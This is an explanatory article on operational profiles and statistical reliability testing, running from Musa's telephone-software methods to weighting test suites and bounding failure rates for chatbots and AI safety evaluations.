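# Operational profiles and real usage logs for weighting AI test situations

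## Operational profiles and the effect of test weights

An operational profile is a list of the ways people use a system, with the probability of each. Software engineers write one so that their tests roughly match the proportions in which people will use a program. The same can be done for chatbots. If four in five messages to a shop's chatbot ask where a parcel is, a tester who knows this can estimate how often customers will get a bad answer. John Musa and his colleagues at Bell Labs worked out a procedure for telephone software. Companies that run language models can now estimate the probabilities from usage logs, which are records of real requests or conversations.

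### Faults, failures and types of request

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is an occasion when the system behaves wrongly in use. Suppose the shop's assistant applies a 30-day return period to everything, although the shop allows only 14 days for electronics. This one fault causes a failure each time the assistant tells a customer that headphones can be returned within 30 days, so it may cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody asks.

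*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen case. Strigini and Littlewood add that nobody can properly count the faults in a program, because a fault has no definite boundaries until someone fixes it, and two programmers may fix the same failure in different ways. Counting is even harder with a language model, because its failures usually can't be traced to a line of code.

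The failure rate is the probability that one request, drawn from a stated profile, ends in a failure, and it can change with the profile. A customer who buys only books never encounters the headphones fault, and so has a lower failure rate than a customer who buys electronics from the same shop through the same assistant. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) centres his argument about how to assess chatbots on this dependence on the user.

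In principle, a profile gives a probability to every possible input. There are too many inputs for that, so testers group them into situation types, then count use and allot tests by type. They build the types from attributes, such as language and topic, and each attribute has levels. The type "a question in Spanish about a return" combines the level "Spanish" for language with the level "returns" for topic.

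With the types in place, the failure rate is a weighted sum:

failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a request belongs to type i, and fᵢ is the failure rate within that type. Each fᵢ is an average over the requests in that type, so the tester has to pick realistic requests within each type as well as get the shares pᵢ right.

### A worked example

Say the shop's assistant gets three types of request.

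| Request type | Share of use | Failure rate within the type | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery questions | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Returns | 19% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Disputed charges | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.37% |

The true failure rate is 0.37%, or about one request in 270. Just over half of failures come from returns, which are neither the most common request type nor the most error-prone.

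Suppose a tester writes 3,000 tests, 1,000 of each type. On average, 1 delivery test, 10 returns tests and 100 disputed-charge tests fail. That makes 111 failures in 3,000 tests, or 3.7%, ten times the rate that customers experience. Even if every test result is correct, the test weights make the overall rate wrong, because disputed charges make up a third of the suite but only a hundredth of real use.

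The tester can correct the figure without rerunning any tests. Putting the three measured rates into the formula with the profile's shares gives 0.37%. Alternatively, the tester can weight each result by its type's share of use divided by that type's share of the suite. A delivery test then counts 2.4 times (0.80 divided by one third), a returns test 0.57 times and a disputed-charge test 0.03 times. The weighted number of failures is 2.4 + 5.7 + 3 = 11.1, and 11.1 in 3,000 is again 0.37%. Both methods require a record of each test's type, so the correction can't be made from an overall pass rate alone.

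Testing some cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results, known as importance sampling, gives a more reliable estimate of how often rare cases fail. In a suite of 1,000 tests that follows the profile exactly, disputed charges get 10 tests. For a rare class of inputs with these same numbers (1% of use, 10% failing), Strigini and Littlewood find a 35% chance that the 10 tests show no failures and a 26% chance that they show two or more, which would overstate the failure rate. With 100 tests of the rare class, there is a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures.

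The choice of test proportions has little effect on the precision of the overall figure. With 3,000 tests, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points if the tests follow the profile and about 0.10 if the tester runs equal numbers for each situation and reweights the results. If the tester runs equal numbers and forgets to reweight, the figure is off by 3.3 percentage points.

### Estimating how often a system fails, and finding faults to fix

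Operational testing estimates the failure rate by sampling cases as often as they occur in real use. Fault-finding testing, which many engineers call debug testing, uses cases the tester chose because they are likely to fail. Zhao compares the two to a driving examination and driving lessons. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the proportion of failed manoeuvres in lessons is a poor estimate of how often the learner makes mistakes on the way to work.

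The two purposes call for different weights. In the shop example, 3,000 tests in the profile's proportions produce about 11 failures, while the equal-numbers suite produces 111, so the second is more useful to someone who wants failures to study. Briand's (2010) lecture slides, *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, state the usual view that testing by profile is good for estimating reliability but not very effective at finding defects.

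Strigini and Littlewood are less sure about the second half of that. When tests follow the profile, the chance of exposing a fault is proportional to its size, so the faults that trouble users most tend to be found first. A method that finds many faults may find mostly tiny ones. The example shows how a raw count of failures can mislead. Disputed charges account for 100 of the 111 failures, but removing them all would lower the failure rate only from 0.37% to 0.27%. Removing only the 10 failures in returns would lower it to 0.18%.

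That comparison treats all failures as equally bad. If a wrong answer about a disputed charge costs a customer a month's rent, the tester has a reason to test disputed charges more heavily, whatever their share of use. The operational profile doesn't record severity, the harm a failure does. Strigini and Littlewood accept severity as a sound reason to test one part of a system more heavily, and they recommend writing it down as a stricter reliability requirement for that part. They are warier of shifting tests towards a part only because someone suspects it is failure-prone, since acting on a wrong hunch can do more harm than good.

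### What a run without failures proves

Testers often see no failures, but an observed failure rate of zero is not a credible estimate of the true rate. By the "rule of three", if n independent tests drawn from the profile produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance that one test passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. A clean run of 300 tests gives a bound of about 1%, and a clean run of 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

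If the tester wants 99% confidence in the 0.1% figure, the requirement rises to about 4,600 tests without a failure. One failure raises the total to 6,635, according to the tables in Strigini and Littlewood. They also write that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that has run for some length of time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Most AI safety test suites are too small to support strong claims of this kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to such suites. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and none in 2,100 prompts, the largest suite it covers, gives 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would have a 73.1% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used set of forbidden requests.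 These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the suite. Researchers choose those prompts because they are dangerous, so the bounds don't apply to the failure rate for ordinary customers.

The same thing happens with the shop. If all 3,000 tests in the equal-numbers suite passed, the bound on the overall failure rate would be 0.24% rather than 0.1%. Delivery questions make up 80% of use but got only 1,000 tests, so their failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, and 80% of 0.3% is 0.24%. Tests that follow the profile give a better overall bound but very little evidence about the rare type. Showing that disputed charges fail less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests of disputed charges with no failures, and a suite in the profile's proportions includes that many only at 30,000 tests.

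### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The estimate depends on the tester having the right profile. If disputed charges are really 2% of requests and delivery questions 79%, the failure rate is 0.47%, more than a quarter higher than estimated, because of a one-point mistake about a rare type of request. Strigini and Littlewood note that errors in the profile can in theory make the estimate wrong by any amount. Some authors hold that the errors likely in practice do little damage, but Strigini and Littlewood thought there was too little experience to know in advance which approximations are safe.

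The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 questions and has a program reword each one 30 times, the suite has 3,000 tests. But if the rewordings of a question nearly always pass or fail together, the suite carries about as much information as 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is close to 3% instead of 0.1%. The measured failure rate can also be too high. If one of the 100 questions happens to trigger a rare fault, all 30 of its rewordings fail, and the measured rate is 1% when the true rate may be far lower.

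The estimated failure rate also depends on the grader, the model or person that decides whether a response counts as a failure. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, a bound of 0.1% becomes about 0.17%. False alarms distort the estimate more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, the shop's assistant will appear to fail about 1.4% of the time, and most of the recorded failures will be the grader's mistakes. Drug trials that record no side effects raise the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

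### Why language models make profiles harder to write

An engineer can list most of the operations a telephone exchange carries out, but people type whatever they like to a chatbot. Sorting the messages into types makes the list manageable, but it hides differences in wording that affect the answer. A calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same request, whereas a language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, varied by as much as 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Current models may well vary less. The experiment also doesn't show how often real users write in the formats that lower accuracy, so alongside the profile Zhao wants a second distribution describing how people word each type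 of request.

Five attributes with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, and even a large log will contain no examples of many of them. Estimating the missing combinations by measuring each attribute separately and multiplying the shares can give wrong weights when the attributes are related. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that reads descriptions of hospital patients: if 45% of the patients are male and 10% are pregnant, multiplying makes 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men. The error is harder to notice when the combination is possible. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers write in Spanish and 1% of its requests dispute a charge. After a billing error in one country, almost all of the disputes might be in Spanish, so Spanish disputes would be nearly 1% of use, but a profile built from separate shares would give them 0.1%.

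It is also unclear whether one test should be a single reply or a whole conversation. A delivery question takes one message and one reply, whereas a disputed charge may take ten of each. Those ten replies are not independent tests, because an early mistake by the assistant changes what the customer writes next. The tester has to choose a unit and decide what to record when a customer gives up halfway.

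Finally, usage changes over time. Strigini and Littlewood observed in 1997 that people take up new functions in ways the designers did not foresee, and that adding a function can alter how often people use the old ones. Chatbot users keep finding new uses even when the maker adds no functions. After such a change, the tester can still use some of the old test results. If disputed charges rise from 1% to 5% of requests and delivery questions fall by the same amount, the tester can put the new shares into the formula and get a failure rate of 0.77% without running new tests. This works only if the failure rate within each type has stayed the same, so it is unreliable if the new disputes differ in kind from the old ones or the company has changed the model.

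## Bell Labs: writing an operational profile for telephone software

In 1973 John Musa was a software manager at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and his team was under pressure to deliver more reliable software sooner and for less money. He and two colleagues described the operational profile in a 1987 textbook. As Musa explains in *The Operational Profile* (1996), they wanted tests to resemble real use so that the reliability they measured would reflect that use.

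In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) turned the idea into a procedure. He also promised managers with a fixed release date that if they had to stop testing early, the most-used operations would have been tested the most, and the software would be about as reliable as anyone could have made it in the time.

### Five profiles, from the buyer down to the code

The procedure starts with who buys the system and narrows to what the software does. It has five lists, which give each entry's share of use. An imaginary company that makes office telephone exchanges will serve as an example.

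The customer profile lists groups of buyers who will use the system in similar ways. The company's hospital customers account for 40% of use and its retail customers for 60%. Sales records and marketing forecasts can supply these shares, but someone has to convert purchases into use, because a hospital with 2,000 telephones uses the system more than a shop with five.

The user profile covers the people who operate the system, who are often not its buyers. Most of them only make calls. A few administer the exchange, and they account for 2% of use in hospitals and 1% in retailers. Weighting these shares by the customer profile gives administrators 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.4% of all use.

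The system-mode profile divides use by working conditions, such as ordinary traffic, overload and maintenance. An overloaded exchange may handle the same call differently, so the engineer may want to test overload separately. Suppose administrators use only maintenance mode and nobody else uses it. Maintenance mode then has the same share of use as the administrators, 1.4%.

The functional profile lists tasks as users think of them, and an engineer can write it before anyone has designed the software. If half of what administrators do is add new extensions, that function makes up 0.7% of use.

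The operational profile lists tasks as the software carries them out, and one function may become several operations. Suppose one request in ten asks for an extension number that is already taken, and separate code handles those requests. That operation has a probability of 0.07%, so about seven in 10,000 tests drawn from the profile would exercise it.

Musa later shortened the procedure. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014), a tutorial based on his courses, starts with the "initiators", anyone or anything that can start an operation. Customer and user types now only help engineers find the initiators. Engineers list the operations for each initiator and ask an expert to check the list. Then they estimate how often each operation occurs and divide each estimate by the total. A typical product has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each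 takes about half an hour of staff time.

As a rough guide, two operations should differ by more than 100 lines of code, so that each test has a good chance of exposing something new. That rule doesn't apply to a language model, which runs the same code for a parcel question as for a disputed charge.

### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers new to the method often worried that they had no usage figures, but Musa thought another department usually had them. He wrote in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for testers, that companies rarely approve a new product without a business case, which has to estimate how much people will use each function. A telephone company also has billing records, which count calls. For existing functions, engineers can use logs from the previous release. Williams and Musa advise building usage recording into the software so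 that the next profile can be based on measured use.

A new feature has no logs, so the tutorial recommends asking the marketing staff or using the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing the others'. If nobody can say which of several rare operations is the most common, the engineer can group them and give each the same probability.

Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, ranks organisations on five levels. At the second level, engineers use field data where they have it and estimates where they don't. They measure the actual profile in the field only at the fifth level, which suggests that he expected most organisations to rely partly on estimates.

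He also argued that a profile with errors is far better than no profile. That is plausible for dividing up tests, because rough figures are enough to tell a common operation from a rare one. It is less convincing for predicting a failure rate.

### Fone Follower: from probabilities to tests

Musa's standard example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they will be at different times, and the service forwards incoming voice and fax calls there. If nobody answers a voice call, the service pages the subscriber (if they have a pager) and then sends the call to voicemail. Musa adapted the example from a real AT&T project but changed some details to protect the company's data, so its probabilities aren't AT&T's measurements.

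He published more than one version of the profile. The table below gives the probabilities from his 1999 paper and from the tutorial, with the tutorial's allotment of 500 tests. The last column reflects two further rules, one for rare operations and one for critical operations.

| Operation | Probability, 1999 paper | Probability, tutorial | Tests by probability | Tests after the further rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
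| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 0.21 | 105 | 105 |
| Voice call, no pager, unanswered | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 0.19 | 95 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 0.17 | 85 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 0.12 | 0.13 | 65 | 65 |
| Voice call, pager, page unanswered | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 45 | 45 |
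| Check of a section of the number database | 0.009 | 0.009 | 5 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 2 |

In the 1999 version, incoming calls make up 89% of operations, so the telephone network, not a subscriber, usually starts an operation. An engineer who listed only what subscribers do would have missed most of the system's use.

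Williams and Musa decide how many tests to write before dividing them up. At eight new tests per thousand lines of code, Fone Follower's 80,000 lines need 640 tests. The staff have 1,800 hours and each test takes three, so they have time for 600. The budget would pay for 800. Williams and Musa choose 600 because staff time is the tightest limit. In their table, the basic version of the service gets 500.

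Next the tester has to choose, say, which 85 fax calls to make. The StickyMinds article recommends dividing the possible inputs into classes that the software processes differently, such as faxes forwarded to a local number, and choosing each class with equal probability. This is a weakness if the tests are meant to estimate a failure rate. If 90% of forwarded faxes go to local numbers and there are three classes of destination, only about a third of the fax tests will be local.

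The team allots test time separately, because it runs many tests more than once. Williams and Musa first divide the hours between versions of the product. They multiply each version's share of field use by how much it differs from the basic version and by how risky its new parts are, then divide the hours in proportion to the results. For example, a Japanese version that has 20% of use, differs in half its code and carries no extra risk scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The basic version scores 0.8, so the Japanese version gets a ninth of the time, or about 36 of 320 hours.

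For each version, the team first runs every new test separately and sets aside time to rerun tests after each change. Most of the remaining time goes to load testing, in which many operations run together as they would in the field. A program picks operations at random according to the profile's probabilities, and may pick the same test more than once. With the 1999 figures, about 15% of its picks are fax calls.

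During this phase the team tracks failures per million calls against a target. Musa shows Fone Follower starting with a failure rate almost 16 times its target. He would consider a release only once the estimated rate had fallen to half the target, to leave room for error. The estimate may rise suddenly if someone changes the proportions of the tests halfway through, which he names as one of the two most common causes of such a rise.

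Williams and Musa use a small calculation to justify testing in proportion to use. A system has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it works nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

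By the same arithmetic, spending all ten hours on A gives 1.0, which is better still. So the example supports testing the most-used operation first, but it doesn't show that testers should divide their time in proportion to use. In practice, the last fault in A would probably take much longer than an hour to find, which is a reason to move on to B earlier. Researchers have also disputed whether testing by use beats deliberately looking for faults.

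### Rare operations and critical operations

Adding a subscriber has a probability of 0.0005, so its proportional share of 500 tests is a quarter of a test. Under the tutorial's rule, every operation gets at least one test, but engineers may skip an operation that is both very rare and harmless, or combine similar rare operations into one. Musa goes further and suggests using the profile during product design to leave out operations that too few people would use to justify their cost.

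Recovery from a hardware failure is much rarer, at one operation in a million, but subscribers may lose service if it fails. Williams and Musa call an operation critical if its success adds great value and its failure does great damage to human life, finances or the system's capability. They set a stricter reliability target for critical operations, as Strigini and Littlewood also recommend.

The team starts from a target of 200 failures per million calls for Fone Follower as a whole. This total covers every component, because subscribers don't care which one caused a failure. The team therefore subtracts the 95 failures it expects from the telephone network, 4 from the operating system and 1 from the hardware, which leaves 100 for its own software. The target for hardware recovery is 0.025 failures per million calls.

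The "acceleration factor" is the first target divided by the second, 100 / 0.025 = 4,000. The number of tests is then 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2. With one test each for adding and deleting a subscriber, the total is 504. The team can run all 504 or reduce the larger allotments to bring the total back to 500.

Even if both recovery tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of recovery is 78%. Recovery comes up about once in a million calls, so if the target counts failures per million calls of every kind, it allows one recovery in 40 to fail. Showing this would take about 120 tests without a failure. The acceleration factor gives recovery far more tests than its frequency would, but still too few to show that the software meets the target.

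Musa adds some protection by including every critical operation in the regression test, which the team runs after each significant change. Repeating the same two tests can reveal that a change has broken the recovery code, but it adds little evidence about kinds of hardware failure that neither test covers.

The tester also has to reweight the extra recovery tests, as in the shop example. Otherwise one failed recovery test among the 504 would look like 2,000 failures per million calls, or twenty times the target.

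### What AT&T claimed for Definity

The best-known success of Musa's methods is the Definity PBX, a telephone exchange that a business installs on its own premises. The StickyMinds article reports that AT&T applied the methods to two releases of the international version. Customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long, and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of systems then ran in the field for two years without a serious outage.

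These are large improvements, but the profile was only one of several changes. Jensen (1995), in *A software reliability engineering success story*, describes a series of quality initiatives on Definity over about five years, including testing by operational profile and incremental development, in which a team builds and checks a product in stages. Jensen credits the initiatives together for more satisfied customers and lower costs. Incremental development could by itself shorten testing and reduce the faults that reach customers. To separate the two effects, AT&T would have needed a comparable release that was developed the same way but tested without the profile.

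Musa was selling courses on the method when he repeated these figures, so he had a financial interest in it. If the tenfold drop is in the raw number of reports, it also depends partly on how many customers had each release and how heavily they used it.

### When tests and real use have different profiles

An earlier Bell Labs case gives more direct evidence about prediction. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a team that used an operational profile to choose tests for a large industrial system, then predicted the system's reliability from the failures recorded during testing. When selected customers tried the system in a beta test, the measured reliability differed from the prediction. The team attributed the gap to differences between the operational profiles in testing and in the beta test, and proposed changes to its system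 testing.

A mismatched profile is a plausible explanation for the gap, but not the only one. Customers may report failures that testers overlook, or overlook failures that testers would record. To check, one can reweight the test results with the profile from the beta test and see whether the new prediction matches.

Wohlin argues in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that errors in an operational profile will probably make a system look more reliable than it is. Engineers test most thoroughly where they expect the most use, and fix the faults they find there. If people use other parts more than expected, they run less-tested code. This argument applies when the team fixes faults during testing. If the team only measures a finished system, the wrong profile could give a reliability figure that is too high or too low.

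Wohlin proposes recalculating reliability for a new profile without running the tests again. The team estimates how many faults each part contained before testing, subtracts those it has found, and simulates use with the new probabilities. In his invented example, a system with four telephone services has an estimated 15 faults, and testing finds seven, leaving eight. Under the old profile, the system meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures, but under the new one the simulated gaps are mostly between 1 and 30. The team should therefore test further before usage changes. The method depends on a good estimate of the remaining faults, and Wohlin says it needs more research and practical experience.

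### Usage models for sequences of actions

A list of operations shows how often people perform each action, but not in what order. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, describe a usage model that includes the order, in the form of a Markov chain. The engineer lists the states a user can be in, the possible moves from each state, and the probability of each move. A random walk through the chain, from the start of a session to its end, makes one test case. The National Research Council's *Testing Software-Intensive Systems* (1998) recommended that US military test agencies base their software tests on operational profiles and models of this kind.

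Conversations with a chatbot also have an order. Suppose some customers of the online shop dispute a charge, and the tester estimates these probabilities from its logs:

| Customer's latest message | Gives details next | Objects next | Leaves next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint about a charge | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Details of the order | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Objection to the reply | 0% | 40% | 60% |

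The tester can calculate an operational profile from the chain. An average conversation contains one complaint, 0.7 messages with details and 0.58 objections. The figure for objections is the 35% chance of reaching a first objection, divided by the 60% chance of leaving after each one. Objections are therefore about 26% of customers' messages in these disputes.

The chain also gives the probability of a whole sequence. A customer objects at least three times in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 5.6% of disputes. If one conversation in a hundred is a dispute, that is about one conversation in 1,800. If the assistant correctly refuses a refund twice and then wrongly promises one at the third objection, tests with a single objection would never expose the fault, even if the suite contained them in the right proportion. With the chain, the tester can calculate how rare the sequence is, test it deliberately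 and weight the result accordingly.

In a simple Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. In the table, a customer who has objected five times is therefore as likely to object again as one who has objected once, which is unlikely to be true of real customers. Poore and Trammell deal with this by splitting a state, for example into "first objection", "second objection" and "third or later objection", each with its own probabilities. The number of states then grows quickly. With ten kinds of message, a chain based on the last three messages needs up to 1,000 states, and many of them will have little or no data.

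If there is no information about a state, they suggest giving all its exits equal probability, and they warn against guessing or overstating what is known. Equal probabilities can still be badly wrong, because even the rarest of ten exits gets 10%.

The same chain can have several sets of probabilities. A tester could keep one for ordinary customers and another for people trying to get refunds dishonestly. Poore and Trammell list hazardous and malicious use among the conditions a model can represent.

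With a chatbot, the probabilities also depend on the system under test, because customers respond to what it writes. If a new version explains charges more clearly, fewer customers will object, and the 50% the tester took from the old version's logs will be too high.

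## IBM's failure records and the dispute over testing by usage

Testing in proportion to use is most effective when a few faults cause most of the failures. The best-known evidence that this happens is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which he estimated how often each observed fault would cause a failure. Zhao reports that about a third of the faults would each do so roughly once in 5,000 years. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures.

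These are years of use added up across all machines, so if 5,000 machines run the program, a 5,000-year fault causes a failure on one of them about once a year. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures per year of use, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

Suppose a product has 100 faults. Of these, 33 each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, 62 once in 500 years and 5 once in 5 years. Together the 100 faults cause 1.13 failures a year, and the worst five account for 88% of them. Repairing a fault picked at random prevents 0.011 failures a year on average. If the team waits for a failure in ordinary use and repairs the fault that caused it, that fault will usually be one of the worst five, and the average repair prevents 0.177 failures a year, about 16 times as many.

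In 1990 Richard Cobb and Harlan Mills used Adams's figures to argue this way for testing by usage. They advocated Cleanroom, a method in which programmers use mathematical reasoning to keep faults out of the code and testers then run cases that resemble real use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues note in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998) that Cleanroom developers generally did no testing to find faults, an idea that disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. The testing writer Boris Beizer complained in 1995 that the method led to "false confidence".

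The argument from Adams's figures holds only if testers looking for faults hit large and small ones equally often. A tester with good instincts might find the large ones sooner than ordinary use would. The company's failure records can't settle this, because IBM's testing had already missed every fault in them.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Most early comparisons of testing methods measured the probability that a set of tests would produce at least one failure. Fault-finding testing can do very well on that measure. For example, if disputed charges make up 1% of requests to the shop's assistant and fail 10% of the time, 100 tests of disputed charges would almost certainly produce a failure, while 100 tests sampled from real usage would have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure on a disputed charge.

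| How the tester chooses 100 tests | Delivery | Returns | Disputed charges | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the profile | about 80 | about 19 | about 1 | 31.0% |
| In exact proportion to use | 80 | 19 | 1 | 31.4% |
| Equal numbers | 33 | 33 | 34 | 98.1% |

When a suite has equal numbers of each type, nearly all its chance of finding a failure comes from the disputed charges. The chance that all 34 of them pass is 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%. A suite that follows the profile has about one such test, and the other 99 are of types that seldom fail.

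Yet removing every disputed-charge failure would still lower the overall failure rate only from 0.37% to 0.27%, because customers rarely dispute a charge.

In the table, splitting tests between types in exact proportion to use always does slightly better than random sampling. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu proved in 1994 that such a split is always at least as likely as random sampling to produce a failure. For the short proof, let type i have share pᵢ and failure rate fᵢ, and let n be the number of tests.

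- A randomly drawn test passes with probability p₁(1 − f₁) + … + pₖ(1 − fₖ). Call this A. All n tests pass with probability Aⁿ.
- In the proportional split, type i gets npᵢ tests, which all pass with probability (1 − fᵢ) to the power npᵢ. Multiplying over the types gives Gⁿ, where G is the product of the terms (1 − fᵢ) to the power pᵢ.
- A is the weighted arithmetic mean of the pass rates, and G is their weighted geometric mean with the same weights. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so Gⁿ ≤ Aⁿ, and a run without failures is never more likely under the proportional split.

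A and G are equal only if every type fails at the same rate. In the shop example A is 0.99630 and G is 0.99624, so the gain is small. The guarantee holds only if every npᵢ is a whole number and the tester draws requests within each type as customers make them.

An equal split has no such guarantee. If only delivery questions failed, at a rate of 0.4%, 100 tests allotted in proportion to use would have a 27% chance of producing a failure, and 100 tests split equally would have a 12% chance. The equal split did well in the table because it gave the type that fails most a far larger share of the tests than its share of customer use.

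### The failure rate after repair

Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by the failure rate that remains after repairs, because they thought the chance of seeing a failure was the wrong measure for a team that repairs what it finds.

They define a "failure region", called a fault here, as the set of inputs that one repair would put right. The chance that an input in real use falls in the region is qᵢ, and the chance that one fault-finding test hits it is its detection rate, dᵢ. The model assumes that faults don't overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that each repair removes exactly one fault without creating another.

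After T tests, fault i is still there with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, and if it is there it adds qᵢ to the failure rate. For operational testing the detection rate is simply the fault's size. With m faults, the expected failure rates after repair are:

fault-finding testing: q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)ᵀ

operational testing: q₁(1 − q₁)ᵀ + … + qₘ(1 − qₘ)ᵀ

If there is only one fault, fault-finding testing does better whenever d is larger than q. If one fault-finding test uses as much of the budget as four operational tests, d has to be more than about four times q. With several faults, fault-finding testing is certain to do better if it has the higher detection rate for all of them. If it has the higher rate for only some, the result depends on how large those faults are and how many tests the team can run.

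The shop's assistant illustrates the dependence on the number of tests, assuming that each type of request has one fault, which causes all the failures of that type.

| Tests | Expected failure rate after operational testing | Expected failure rate after equal allotment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 3,000 | 0.013% | 0.029% |

Equal allotment leads until about 1,700 tests. It exposes the disputed-charge fault within a few dozen tests and the returns fault within a few hundred. The delivery fault is harder to find because it appears in only one delivery question in 1,000. Equal allotment devotes only a third of its tests to delivery and operational testing devotes 80%, so operational testing overtakes it.

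Frankl and colleagues found a similar reversal in an example with 20 faults. One causes a failure in 0.1% of requests and the other 19 in 0.01% each. Their fault-finding tester is good at exposing the large fault and almost incapable of exposing the small ones. After 400 tests, operational testing is slightly more likely to have produced a failure (69% against 64%), but fault-finding testing leaves the lower failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%). The failure rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000 tests, operational testing has brought the rate down to 0.07%, while fault-finding testing still leaves it at 0.19% because the small faults remain.

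They also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers find one trivial fault after another and the software hardly improves. It happens when a program has many tiny faults that the testers are good at finding and one large fault that they are not. They consider this more natural than the situation with 20 faults, which they had to adjust carefully to give fault-finding testing a small advantage.

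Averages can hide how often a team reaches its target. Their last example is a program that fails on 1.5% of requests, against a target of 1%. One large fault accounts for 1% of requests, and five small ones account for 0.1% each. The team has six tests. The fault-finding tester runs one test in each of six suspect areas, with a 1% chance of exposing the large fault.

| Method | Chance of at least one failure | Average failure rate after repair | Chance of reaching the target |
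| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Fault-finding, every small fault found | 100% | 0.10% | 100% |
| Fault-finding, each small fault found 70% of the time | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Fault-finding, each small fault found 50% of the time | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |
| Fault-finding, four small faults always found and the fifth 1% of the time | 100% | 1.09% | 2.0% |

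To reach the target, a team must remove either the large fault or all five small ones. A tester who finds each small fault half the time will almost always find at least one, but rarely all five. That tester also has only one chance to find the large fault, while operational testing has six. The example is small and, as Frankl and colleagues admit, somewhat contrived. Still, the fall from 100% to 17.6% is a reason for caution about relying on fault-finding tests to reach a set failure rate.

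The dispute therefore depends on whether testers can guess which faults are large. Frankl and colleagues advise against taking testers' word that they can. They suggest that a large organisation measure how its fault-finding tests compare with operational tests, which would cost little relative to its testing budget. Their model treats all failures as equally harmful, but a team can apply it separately to the severe ones. It also doesn't show how to prove that a system almost never fails, which may be impossible with any affordable amount of testing.

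The assumption about repairs probably fits language models worst. Correcting one line of code in a telephone exchange usually doesn't affect its other operations, but retraining a model to handle disputed charges may also change its answers about returns. The company would have to rerun the returns tests to find out.

### Programs with different faults

In the calculations above, the analyst knows which faults the program contains. Real testers don't know this, so they choose tests that tend to work on programs of that kind. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, modelled this with a population of programs that developers might have written for the same purpose.

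Each program may contain up to ten large faults, each with a 10% chance of being present and causing failures in 0.2% of requests. It may also contain up to 20 small faults, each with a 90% chance of being present and causing failures in 0.002% of requests. A fault-finding test has a 0.0135% chance of hitting each fault that is present, large or small. That is about a fifteenth of an operational test's chance of hitting a large fault, but nearly seven times its chance of hitting a small one.

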